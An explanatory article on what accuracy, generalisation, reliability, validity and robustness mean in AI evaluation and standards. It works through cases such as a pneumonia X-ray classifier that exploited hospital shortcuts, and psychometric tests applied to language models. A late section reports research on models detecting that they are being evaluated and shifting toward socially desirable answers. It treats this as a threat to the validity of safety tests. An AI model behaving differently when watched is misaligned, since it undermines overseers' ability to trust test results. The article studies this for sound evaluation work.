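# What robustness, reliability, validity and generalisation mean in AI evaluation and its standards

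## What do accuracy, generalisation, reliability, validity and robustness mean?

Accuracy, generalisation, reliability, validity and robustness are the main words researchers, engineers and regulators use to describe how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system works and how much a test of it proves. The words came into AI from statistics, engineering and psychological testing and still carry some of their older meanings, so two people who call a system "reliable" may have measured different things. A system can also do well on one of these qualities and badly on another, which matters more now that laws and technical standards set requirements in these terms.

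A single example, a program that reads chest X-rays, can show how the five terms differ. The program is a classifier, which means it sorts inputs into categories. It gives each image a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for images that look more like pneumonia. The hospital picks a threshold, and the program flags every image that scores above it.

### Training data, test data and the distribution they share

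To build such a program, developers collect X-rays that radiologists have already reported on, turn each report into a label ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"), and run an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. The images used for this are the training data. A modern network has millions of adjustable numbers, enough to fit the quirks of its training images, so a good score on those images is weak evidence that the program will work on new ones. Developers therefore keep some labelled images out of training, called held-out test data, and score the finished program on them.

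Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain why this works in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, an introduction for philosophers. Suppose a distribution P describes how often different pairs of image and correct answer occur in some setting. Each labelled image is a random draw (X, Y) from P, where X is the image and Y the correct answer. The program is a function f, and its accuracy is the probability that f(X) = Y on a fresh draw. The share of correct answers on N test images estimates that probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, the chance that the estimate is off by δ or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nδ²). With 10,000 test images, the chance that it is off by two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand.

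The guarantee has two conditions. First, developers must never use the test images to choose or adjust the program, because choosing a program for its test score makes that score overstate its accuracy on fresh cases. Second, the fresh cases must come from the same P as the test cases. Statisticians call draws "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., when they come from the same P and do not influence one another.

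The same-distribution assumption is easy to satisfy within one hospital's archive, because splitting the patients at random gives two groups with about the same mix of ages, scanners and diseases. Nothing guarantees that it holds at another hospital, or at the same hospital three years later. The patients there may be older, the scanner may come from another manufacturer, and the radiologists may write "pneumonia" more readily. A difference between the distribution a system was trained or tested on and the one it is used on is called a distribution shift. There are several kinds of shift, and under all of them the formula above no longer bounds the error, however many test images the developers had.

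### Five questions about the classifier

| Word | Meaning | Question about the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of a system's answers that are correct on a given set of cases | Is it right? |
| Generalisation | Performing well on data not used in training; unless someone names another distribution, the data come from the same one as the training data | Is it right on new patients? |
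| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Does it keep working? |
| Validity | How far evidence supports the interpretation that people place on a test score | Does the test show what we say it shows? |
| Robustness | The degree to which a named property of a system stays stable under a named range of changes | Does it stay right when conditions change? |

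Accuracy is the share of cases a program gets right, and it can mislead when one outcome is rare. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a collection of 3,807 chest X-rays from Indiana, of which 39 showed pneumonia. A program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 99% accurate on that collection, but it would miss every case of pneumonia. It would also be perfectly robust to a new scanner, because it ignores the image. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the program flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Many also report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the program scores a randomly picked diseased case above a randomly picked healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

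In its classical sense, "generalisation" covers only new cases from the distribution the system was trained on. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, extend the term to other distributions and note that it then overlaps with robustness.

The table defines reliability in its engineering sense, as does NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One test before launch cannot show whether a system will keep working, so NIST points to continued testing or monitoring after deployment. People who design exams and questionnaires use "reliability" to mean how consistent scores are when the same thing is measured again. Validity is also easy to confuse with validation. In the NIST framework, validation means confirming with evidence that a system meets the requirements for an intended use, whereas validity is a property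 of a conclusion that somebody draws from a score. Machine-learning engineers also use the term "validation set" for the images on which they tune a program's settings.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that a claim of robustness has to specify what stays stable, what changes and within what range, and how much instability is tolerable. On this view, "the classifier is robust" is incomplete. A checkable version would be that the classifier's AUC falls by no more than 0.03 when the hospital replaces its old scanners with a particular new model.

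### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The same study by Zech and colleagues provides the best-known case of a chest X-ray classifier that tested well and then did worse on X-rays from elsewhere. It was a research simulation with the image networks of its day, and no hospital was using the program on patients. The team gathered 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, and split the data by patient so that nobody's X-rays appeared in both the training and test sets. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

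The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images in the two collections, while NIH supplied about four-fifths of the images without pneumonia. The hospital alone was therefore a strong predictor of the label. The researchers tested a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image without using anything in the images themselves, and it scored 0.861.

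The team also trained a separate network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was correct on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Removing the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because the network could identify it from most regions of the image.

All this shows that networks could have used the shortcut. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the sources. When the two sources had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out patients from those sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out patients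 from those sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Because only the division of cases changed, this is strong evidence that the networks used the shortcut.

The original network's AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was no lower than its AUC on Mount Sinai patients alone (0.805) or NIH patients alone (0.733), which suggests that it did not simply get worse in Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it wrongly flagged 29% of the clear images in the pooled test set, but 77% of those in Indiana and 77% of those from NIH, where it had trained. The 0.931 was a true measurement of generalisation to new patients from the pool, but it was not a valid measure of how well the network could pick out the sick patients within a hospital, which is what a doctor there would want to know.

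Other comparisons in the study do show a loss when a network is tested at a new hospital. A network trained only at NIH fell from 0.750 on its own patients to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and one trained only at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. Neither dropped significantly in Indiana, but with 39 pneumonia cases there, the study could easily have missed a real drop. Labelling may also explain part of the difference between sites, because Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled positive even when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

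Even within one hospital, a model could use differences between scanners to predict disease. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and their patients had different rates of pneumonia. A network distinguished the two sets of images every time.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retina specialists, which made automatic screening attractive. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested a deep-learning algorithm on photographs from the national screening programme. The algorithm had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.96, compared with 0.74 and 0.98 for the programme's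 human graders.

Those figures cover only gradable images. The human grader, the algorithm or both judged 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs too poor to grade, and the researchers warned that excluding them may have inflated the results. The answer key also favoured the algorithm, because the main analysis mostly counted an answer as correct when the grader and algorithm agreed on it. After specialists rechecked a sample of those agreements, the researchers estimated that the algorithm's sensitivity would have been 0.86 with a full check.

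Google researchers then studied a system for the same task in use at eleven Thai clinics, where they observed and interviewed nurses. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that under-resourced clinics struggled to take pictures that met the system's thresholds for image quality. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day. Slow internet connections delayed the rest, and one nurse recalled screening only ten patients in two hours.

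The problem here was missing and late results. A program that rejects a dark, blurred photograph may well be right to do so. In the 2019 study, when specialists reviewed a sample of disputes over whether an image was gradable, they agreed with the algorithm 71% of the time. But a clinic needs a result for each patient, and it can learn little about how often it will get one from a sensitivity computed on gradable images. In the table's terms, the classifier could be accurate on the images it accepted while the service around it fell short on reliability.

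Part of the remedy was to have eye specialists review the ungradable images alongside the patient's records instead of referring the patient automatically, according to Beede (2020) in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, later reported 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease at nine Thai primary care sites, about the same as the retina specialists who reread the images. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, accepted the accuracy but called the wider benefits, such as more patients following up on a referral, "implied but unproven".

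### Standards, and the bodies that write them

According to MIT Technology Review, Google had clearance to use the system in Thailand under the CE mark, which signals that a product meets European requirements. The magazine added that the rules behind such approvals focused mainly on accuracy. If a developer measures accuracy only on gradable images, the result leaves out the rejected fifth.

Much of the meaning of such words in certificates and laws comes from technical standards. A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out agreed definitions, requirements or test methods, so that different organisations can build and check things in the same way. Following one is usually voluntary until a contract, a certification scheme or a law refers to it.

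Three groups of bodies matter most for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations or committees, write their AI standards together as ISO/IEC. NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and its AI framework is guidance that does not bind companies by itself. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. The European Commission has asked them for standards to accompany the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Once the Commission cites such a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

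A debatable definition does limited harm in a research paper, because readers can look at the numbers and apply their own definition. But most people who rely on a certificate see only whether the system passed. Suppose a certification scheme required an AUC of at least 0.90 before a system could be sold. The pooled pneumonia network would pass if the scheme defined this as the AUC on held-out patients from the training hospitals, and fail if it meant the AUC on patients from a hospital the developers had never used.

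Standards also reuse definitions from earlier standards. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, part of a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, takes its terms from two earlier documents, including the general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. When the draft cites a dated document, only that edition applies, so the draft will keep using the vocabulary's 2022 wording until a committee changes the citation. NIST has proposed its own standard on AI testing and plans to begin its draft with definitions of the key terms.

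## Do "reliable" and "valid" describe the AI system or its test?

NIST has used both words to describe AI systems and ways of testing them. Its AI Risk Management Framework lists "valid and reliable" among the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. In its *Outline* (2025) of its planned testing standard, NIST promises to define validity and reliability "of a TEVV approach" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation).

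If a report gives a reliability of 0.80 without explanation, the figure could describe a system or a set of test scores, because engineers and psychometricians use the word differently. Engineers measure a system's reliability over a period of time. If an X-ray screening service breaks down at a steady average rate of once every 750 hours, its reliability over a 168-hour week is the chance that it gets through the week without a breakdown, which is exp(−168/750), or about 0.80. Psychometricians, who design and study psychological and educational tests, measure the reliability of a set of scores. For them, a reliability of 0.80 means that 80% of the variance in the scores reflects lasting differences between the people who took the test, and the rest is random error.

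Grote and colleagues add a usage from philosophy. They first use "reliability" to mean generalisation in its classical sense, then discuss "computational reliabilism", the view that a user may trust a model's output if the model has a history of correct outputs. Both uses apply the word to the model and how people use it, so neither is the psychometric sense.

### How psychometricians calculate reliability

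Classical test theory splits each observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test in the same conditions. The error is whatever pushes one sitting above or below that average, such as a lucky guess or a noisy room. Errors average out to zero and, by assumption, do not correlate with true scores, so the variances add up:

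Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots, can take the place of the people in this example. Suppose researchers run many models through a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If the models' true scores have a variance of 80 and the errors have a variance of 20, the observed scores have a variance of 100 and the reliability is 80/100, or 0.8.

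Reliability limits how well the scores can predict anything else. Take an outside criterion C, such as the share of real customer requests that each model resolves. Random errors do not correlate with C, so the correlation between the benchmark and the criterion is

Corr(X, C) = Corr(T, C) × √(Var(T) / Var(X))

A test with a reliability of 0.8 cannot correlate with a criterion above √0.8, about 0.89, even if true scores track the criterion perfectly. If the criterion also contains error, the ceiling drops to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a text on testing workers, warns that foremen's ratings usually have low reliability, so a hiring test can hardly be expected to correlate highly with them. The same applies to a benchmark checked against human ratings of a model's answers. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.8 and the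 ratings 0.5, the ceiling is √(0.8 × 0.5), about 0.63, so an observed correlation of 0.5 is about four-fifths of the maximum.

Reliability also depends on which models are tested. If the same benchmark, with the same error variance of 20, is used to compare only the few best models, the variance of their true scores might also be 20, and the reliability would be 0.5. A benchmark can therefore rank a wide range of models quite well but be poor at ranking the best ones, which are the models most leaderboard readers want to compare.

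Testers estimate reliability by repeating the measurement in some form. They give the same test twice, give two versions of it, check whether results from different questions on one test are consistent, or compare two markers' scores. For language models, they can run the same questions again or reword them.

### A repeatable test can measure the wrong thing

The "true score" T in this model is the part of a score that repeats, whether or not it reflects what the test is meant to measure. If something irrelevant pushes a score in the same direction every time, its effect is part of T and counts towards reliability. The pneumonia network's AUC of 0.931 would probably have been about the same on another random sample of patients from the same two sources, where the hospital would have been an equally good shortcut.

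*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in language models. The researchers gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use on people, covering sexism, racism and moral values. They then looked at related behaviour: how the models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to a US city, and advised people on everyday dilemmas.

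The researchers rated the questionnaires' reliability as moderate overall. When they reworded the questions, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 150 Americans. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon changed little. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. On the sexism questionnaire, only 19% of the answers from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, stayed the same. The scores also correlated with one another as psychological theory predicts, and the correlation between sexism and racism was 0.47.

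But the scores did not match behaviour. On sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so the models that scored best on the questionnaire tended to do worst on the task. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training while a request for a reference letter does not. A model trained to refuse to endorse sexist statements can do so very consistently, which would raise the test's reliability even if the test were a poor measure of bias in the letters the model writes.

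The behavioural comparison covered only 16 models, because another could not follow the task instructions, and it used one kind of task for each trait. Counting gender-stereotyped words in letters is also a debatable measure of sexism. Still, anyone who had used these questionnaires to choose the less biased model for these tasks would have chosen badly.

### Validity belongs to a conclusion

The joint testing standards of the American educational and psychological associations tie validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so a test is not valid in itself. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The paper adds that this view is widely held but not universal.

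Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. From the same score, one person concludes that it can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, and another that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. The second conclusion needs far more evidence, because Olympiad problems reveal little about common sense or adaptability.

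Under the proposed framework, an evaluator first asks whether a claim is about something directly measurable (a criterion) or an abstract quality (a construct), and then whether the test measured that thing. The paper's example is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. If the claim is only that a system answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences, the main things to check are whether GPQA covers the subjects fairly and whether the result holds for other such questions. If the claim is that GPQA scores predict scores on a doctoral qualifying exam, someone has to show that the two are correlated. A claim about general reasoning also needs evidence that the questions measure reasoning and not, say, memory.

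This approach lets an imperfect benchmark support a modest claim, which seems right. It does not specify how much evidence is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own grades for the GPQA claims subjective. For claims about abstract qualities, the approach also needs a map of how those qualities relate to each other and to things people can observe. They concede that no explicit map exists for AI.

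### Construct, content, internal and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, is meant to probe a model's informal reasoning, but solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but want more clarity when people read the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". Two common checks are convergent validity, which means that scores agree with other measures of the same quality, and discriminant validity, which means that they don't closely track measures of different qualities. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that some scores for mathematical reasoning correlate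 with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence of validity than it seems. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a new benchmark for "general intelligence" on which the same models do well as on existing benchmarks. All of the benchmarks might reflect how much computation went into training the models.

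Content validity is about how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over questions, law counts nearly six times as much as chemistry, and Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should be a better sign of general intelligence. Coverage can also be too narrow within a subject. AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues warn that a benchmark built only from such questions would not predict how well models handle larger numbers.

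Internal validity is whether a score has the cause that the researchers give for it. When other researchers tested models on newly written questions like those in GSM8K, performance dropped significantly. The likely reason is contamination, meaning that the original questions or close relatives of them were in the training data. A rise in GSM8K scores might then reflect better mathematics or better recall. A model may also lose points for layout alone if a benchmark demands answers in a strict computer-readable format. Bean and colleagues treat these problems as threats to construct validity, and the two kinds of validity overlap. The remedy is to change one thing at a time, as Zech and colleagues did when they varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between hospitals.

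External validity is the degree to which a conclusion holds beyond the setting of the test. In the classic AI example, Recht and colleagues built new test sets in 2019 for two image-classification benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedure. As Sühr and colleagues recount, individual models' accuracy differed a good deal between the old and new sets, while their ranking held. The conclusion that one model beats another therefore carried over to the new images, but the accuracy figures did not. Later work found that the ranking is stable only among models with the same training data.

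Researchers classify types of validity differently. Bean and colleagues use "construct validity" as the overall term and place content validity under it. Salaudeen and colleagues make it one of five kinds, alongside content, external, criterion and consequential validity, the last of which concerns the effects of using a test. Saying that a benchmark "has construct validity" can therefore be a broader or narrower claim, depending on which classification the writer uses.

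### External validity and generalisation

Generalisation is about whether a system works on other data, while external validity is about whether a conclusion holds in other settings. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

A test result's external validity is separate from the system's ability to generalise. Suppose a study finds that a pneumonia classifier ranks patients much worse at hospitals outside its training data, and twenty more hospitals get the same result. The study's conclusion has excellent external validity because the classifier consistently generalises badly to other hospitals. Now suppose a developer tests a good classifier on an unusually difficult set of images and reports 70% accuracy, but every clinic that uses it gets 90%. The 70% figure has poor external validity, even though the classifier works well in those clinics.

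People confuse generalisation with external validity because the most common conclusion in AI testing is about the system itself, such as "this system is 93% accurate". Running the system at another hospital tests both whether the system generalises and whether that conclusion holds there. The terms also overlap. Salaudeen and colleagues define external validity by asking whether an evaluation "generalizes", and they cite work on generalisation to new data as an example of benchmarks addressing it.

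*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) separates two forms of external validity that matter for AI. The first is whether results carry over from the test to real use, which overlaps heavily with generalisation. The second is whether a test that works on people also works on AI systems. It has no counterpart in generalisation because it concerns the test rather than the system.

### Validity and validation

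Validation checks a system against its intended use, and verification checks it against its specification. NIST's outline takes both definitions from ISO 9000, an international quality management standard. A software firm can verify an X-ray program against the client's written requirements without knowing much about the hospital. The hospital has to know its own patients, staff and equipment to validate the program.

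A system can pass validation on evidence that does not support the conclusion, as the pneumonia network would have done if a hospital had relied on its pooled AUC. A system can also fail validation because a well-designed test validly shows that it misses too many cases.

Psychometricians use "validation" differently, to mean gathering evidence about a test. In their sense, Jung and colleagues were validating questionnaires, and the language models were the test-takers. A report that somebody "validated" an AI evaluation tool could therefore mean that they checked the tool's software against its users' needs or that they checked what its scores mean.

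### How much evidence do benchmark designers give?

Bean and colleagues systematically reviewed papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The reviewers then answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark was said to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions drawn from it.

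| What the papers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar qualities | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions given, 47.8% concerned qualities with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The figure for statistics may be the most damaging, because that problem is the easiest to fix. In the worked example above, the error variance of 20 means that a typical score is off by about 4.5 points, so a three-point lead for one model would mean very little. Most of these papers gave readers no way to tell whether a lead was meaningful.

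The review examined what authors wrote, so it cannot show that the other 46.6% of benchmarks measure the wrong thing. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. The review's own measurements were only moderately reliable. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages should therefore be treated with some caution, though the 16% would have to be far off for the true figure to be adequate.

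Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluating generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced with ideas such as democracy or ideology. They borrow a framework with four levels. The first is the background concept, which covers all the meanings people attach to a word. Researchers narrow it to an explicit definition, the systematised concept. From that definition they build measurement instruments, such as instructions for human markers, which they use to obtain measurements.

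In their view, AI researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, define a stereotype only broadly, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts. Similarly, tests of whether a model repeats its training data word for word require a choice about whether a match of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough or whether it takes 50. Each of these choices changes what the final number means. An explicit definition also lets people who cannot read the code object to it. Their own project on text that demeans social groups, for example, may have omitted the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

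This is a position paper and reports no experiment showing that the four steps produce better benchmarks, but Bean and colleagues' figures suggest that the second step is often weak.

### Can ideas made for people apply to models?

One objection to applying psychometrics to AI is that it was developed for humans. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not indicate death.

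They make the point precise with measurement invariance, the requirement that a test work the same way in different groups. In their simple model, the answer to question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects it, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. Full invariance requires that people and models with the same ξ give the same distribution of answers. If λᵢ differs between people and models, equal scores need not mean equal traits.

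There is good evidence that personality tests fail this requirement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a standard personality questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits the questionnaire finds in people. Yet Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, sometimes looked acceptable.

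Average scores can hide the problem. Suppose a model answers "4, agree" to every statement on a five-point scale, and half the statements are reverse-scored, so that agreeing with them counts as 2. The model's average is 3.0. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the trait averages ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would seem to have an ordinary personality.

The objection also applies to the reliability formula. Var(T) is a variance across some population, and nobody has settled what the population of language models is. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from the same few base models. Jung and colleagues left out Cronbach's alpha for this reason.

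The usual reply is to distinguish tests from the methods for checking them. Wallach and colleagues say they do not want researchers to transfer human competency tests to AI. Sühr and colleagues want new tests designed for AI and built with the tools of measurement theory. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had already argued for a similar position because developers can see the tasks in a human intelligence test and program the solutions in.

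The reply seems right about the methods, which exposed the failure of the personality questionnaires. Models are easier to study than people in one respect, since a researcher can repeat a question to the same model with the answers in a different order, and the model has no memory of the first attempt. The population problem is harder to resolve. Error variance makes sense for a single model, because one can run it repeatedly and see how much the score varies, but a reliability coefficient only makes sense for a population of models, so whoever reports one should name the models it covers.

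### When a model can tell a test from real use

People behave differently when they know someone is watching, and anyone who tests people has always had to allow for this. The same problem arises with language models if their inputs contain clues that they are in a test, such as an artificial scenario or a long run of questionnaire items, and their behaviour depends on those clues.

Suppose a developer runs a model through 10,000 simulated office tasks and sees no harmful action. If the runs are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful actions in such tests is below about 3 in 10,000. That bound may not hold in real offices if the model behaves differently there. Another 100,000 simulations would give a more precise estimate of behaviour in simulations, but the result could be highly repeatable and still have no external validity.

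Some evidence suggests that this does happen. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* also reports work by Salecha and colleagues (2024) on personality questionnaires. As a model answered more of the items, its answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would take an average score to about the 88th percentile. According to the summary, the shift occurred because the models implicitly detected that they were being evaluated, and it grew with capability. Giving flattering answers on a questionnaire is very different from hiding dangerous behaviour, but the increase with capability is a bad sign for tests of stronger models.

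A model's ability to recognise a test does not prove that it behaves differently when tested. The X-ray study needed a separate experiment to settle the same question about the hospital shortcut. A similar experiment here would run the same tasks with and without the clues and compare the model's behaviour. Removing every clue is difficult because nobody has a complete list of them. The other option is to observe real use, but that may be too late for the most dangerous behaviour.

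*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews safety tests for behaviour that could lead to people losing control of AI systems, and grades them on construct, content and external validity. It leaves out criterion validity because there is no established measure of these behaviours to compare the tests with, whereas a hiring test can be checked against how recruits later perform. Until such a measure exists, the case for trusting these safety tests depends heavily on showing that models behave the same way outside them.

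## Robust in what respect, and against which changes?

A model is robust if a given behaviour stays stable when the setting changes, for example from a test to real use. Researchers who call a system "robust" often don't specify the behaviour, the change, or both. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and found the notion "ill-defined". Some papers were about deliberate attacks and others about ordinary noise, while the survey's own general definition concerns errors in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

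### The four parts of a robustness claim

Freiesleben and Grote build their definition from four parts. The target is whatever has to stay stable, such as a classifier's accuracy. The modifier is what changes, such as the scanner. The domain is the set of changes that count, and the tolerance is the largest change in the target that still counts as stable. In symbols, the target is robust if

for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

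Here T is the target in its reference state, M is the modifier, m is one of the modifier's values, such as one model of scanner, and D is the domain. The expression do(M = m) means that somebody sets the modifier to m, and T | do(M = m) is the target after that change. The function d measures the distance between the target's two states, and α is the tolerance.

Suppose the X-ray classifier is right on 92% of cases with the hospital's old scanner. The hospital is considering three new scanners and will tolerate a change in accuracy of up to 3 percentage points.

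| Scanner | Accuracy | Distance from 92% | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 1 point | Yes |
| B | 90% | 2 points | Yes |
| C | 86% | 6 points | No |

The condition has to hold for every m, so scanner C alone makes the classifier not robust. If the hospital leaves scanner C out of the domain, the same classifier is robust.

That is reasonable if the hospital will never buy scanner C, but misleading if the emergency department already has one. Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain to the user. They argue that the domain cannot include every distribution, because any model's performance drops on some of them. But a developer who chooses the domain after seeing the results can make almost any model pass, so the domain should be fixed before the test.

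The tolerance also depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a larger change in a program that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers than in one that supports clinical decisions.

Robustness can also refer to something other than accuracy, such as a model's individual predictions or the explanations that software gives for them. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes the probability that a classifier is still correct after a change from the probability that it gives the same answer as before. Suppose a classifier is right on 92 of 100 patients. On a new scanner, four of its right answers become wrong and four of its wrong answers become right. Its accuracy is still 92%, but eight patients have a different result. Giving the same answer can also be a mistake, as when a patient's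 pneumonia has cleared up by the second X-ray and the program still reports it. According to Liu, researchers often confuse these definitions and end up with claims that only seem to contradict each other.

### Why the formula says "do"

The do-operator comes from research on causal inference, where it distinguishes making a change from observing a difference. Suppose scanner C is a portable machine in the emergency department, where patients are sicker and harder to scan. The 86% accuracy then reflects both the scanner and the patients. To isolate the scanner's effect, the hospital could randomly assign comparable patients to the old scanner or scanner C. If accuracy on scanner C was then 90%, the classifier would be robust to the change of scanner, and replacing the machine would do little to improve accuracy in the emergency department.

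Freiesleben and Grote require only that the target would stay stable under the changes, so nobody has to carry out every one. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021) uses a similar idea. The researcher writes down a model of how causes produce the data, lists the interventions that seem plausible, and calculates the classifier's worst performance across them. The result depends on the quality of the causal model and the list.

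### Does an improvement count as a failure?

Distance is symmetric, so a rise in accuracy counts the same as an equal fall. If a fourth scanner raised the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 97%, the distance would be 5 points and the classifier would fail, even though it had improved. Freiesleben and Grote's wording has the same consequence, because it limits changes in the target without specifying their direction.

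For accuracy, the simple fix is to replace d with the drop in performance, counting any gain as zero. The drop is not strictly a distance, but the rest of the formula works as before.

For some targets, the symmetric version is right. If the target is the share of patients that the program flags, and the hospital has hired enough radiologists to review 10%, a rise to 15% is a problem, and so is a fall to 5% if the rate of disease has not changed. Even a large gain in accuracy is worth checking, since the networks in Zech and colleagues' experiment scored best on their own hospitals when they had a shortcut to exploit. Anyone claiming robustness should therefore state which direction of change counts.

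### Is a yes-or-no verdict useful?

Freiesleben and Grote call robustness a "binary predicate", meaning that a system either stays within the tolerance or does not. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues instead argue in *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) that a system can only be more or less robust than the alternatives. A change in conditions can make the task itself harder, they reason, so even an ideal system would do worse. If scanner C takes blurry pictures, the best possible reader might lose 6 points too. A rival classifier that fell from 92% to 80% on the same pictures would be the less robust of the two.

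A developer needs this comparison to decide whether retraining could recover the loss. The hospital must decide whether to use the program with scanner C. A patient whose pneumonia goes unnoticed is no better off because the picture was hard to read, so the hospital needs a limit on how poorly the program may perform, whatever the cause.

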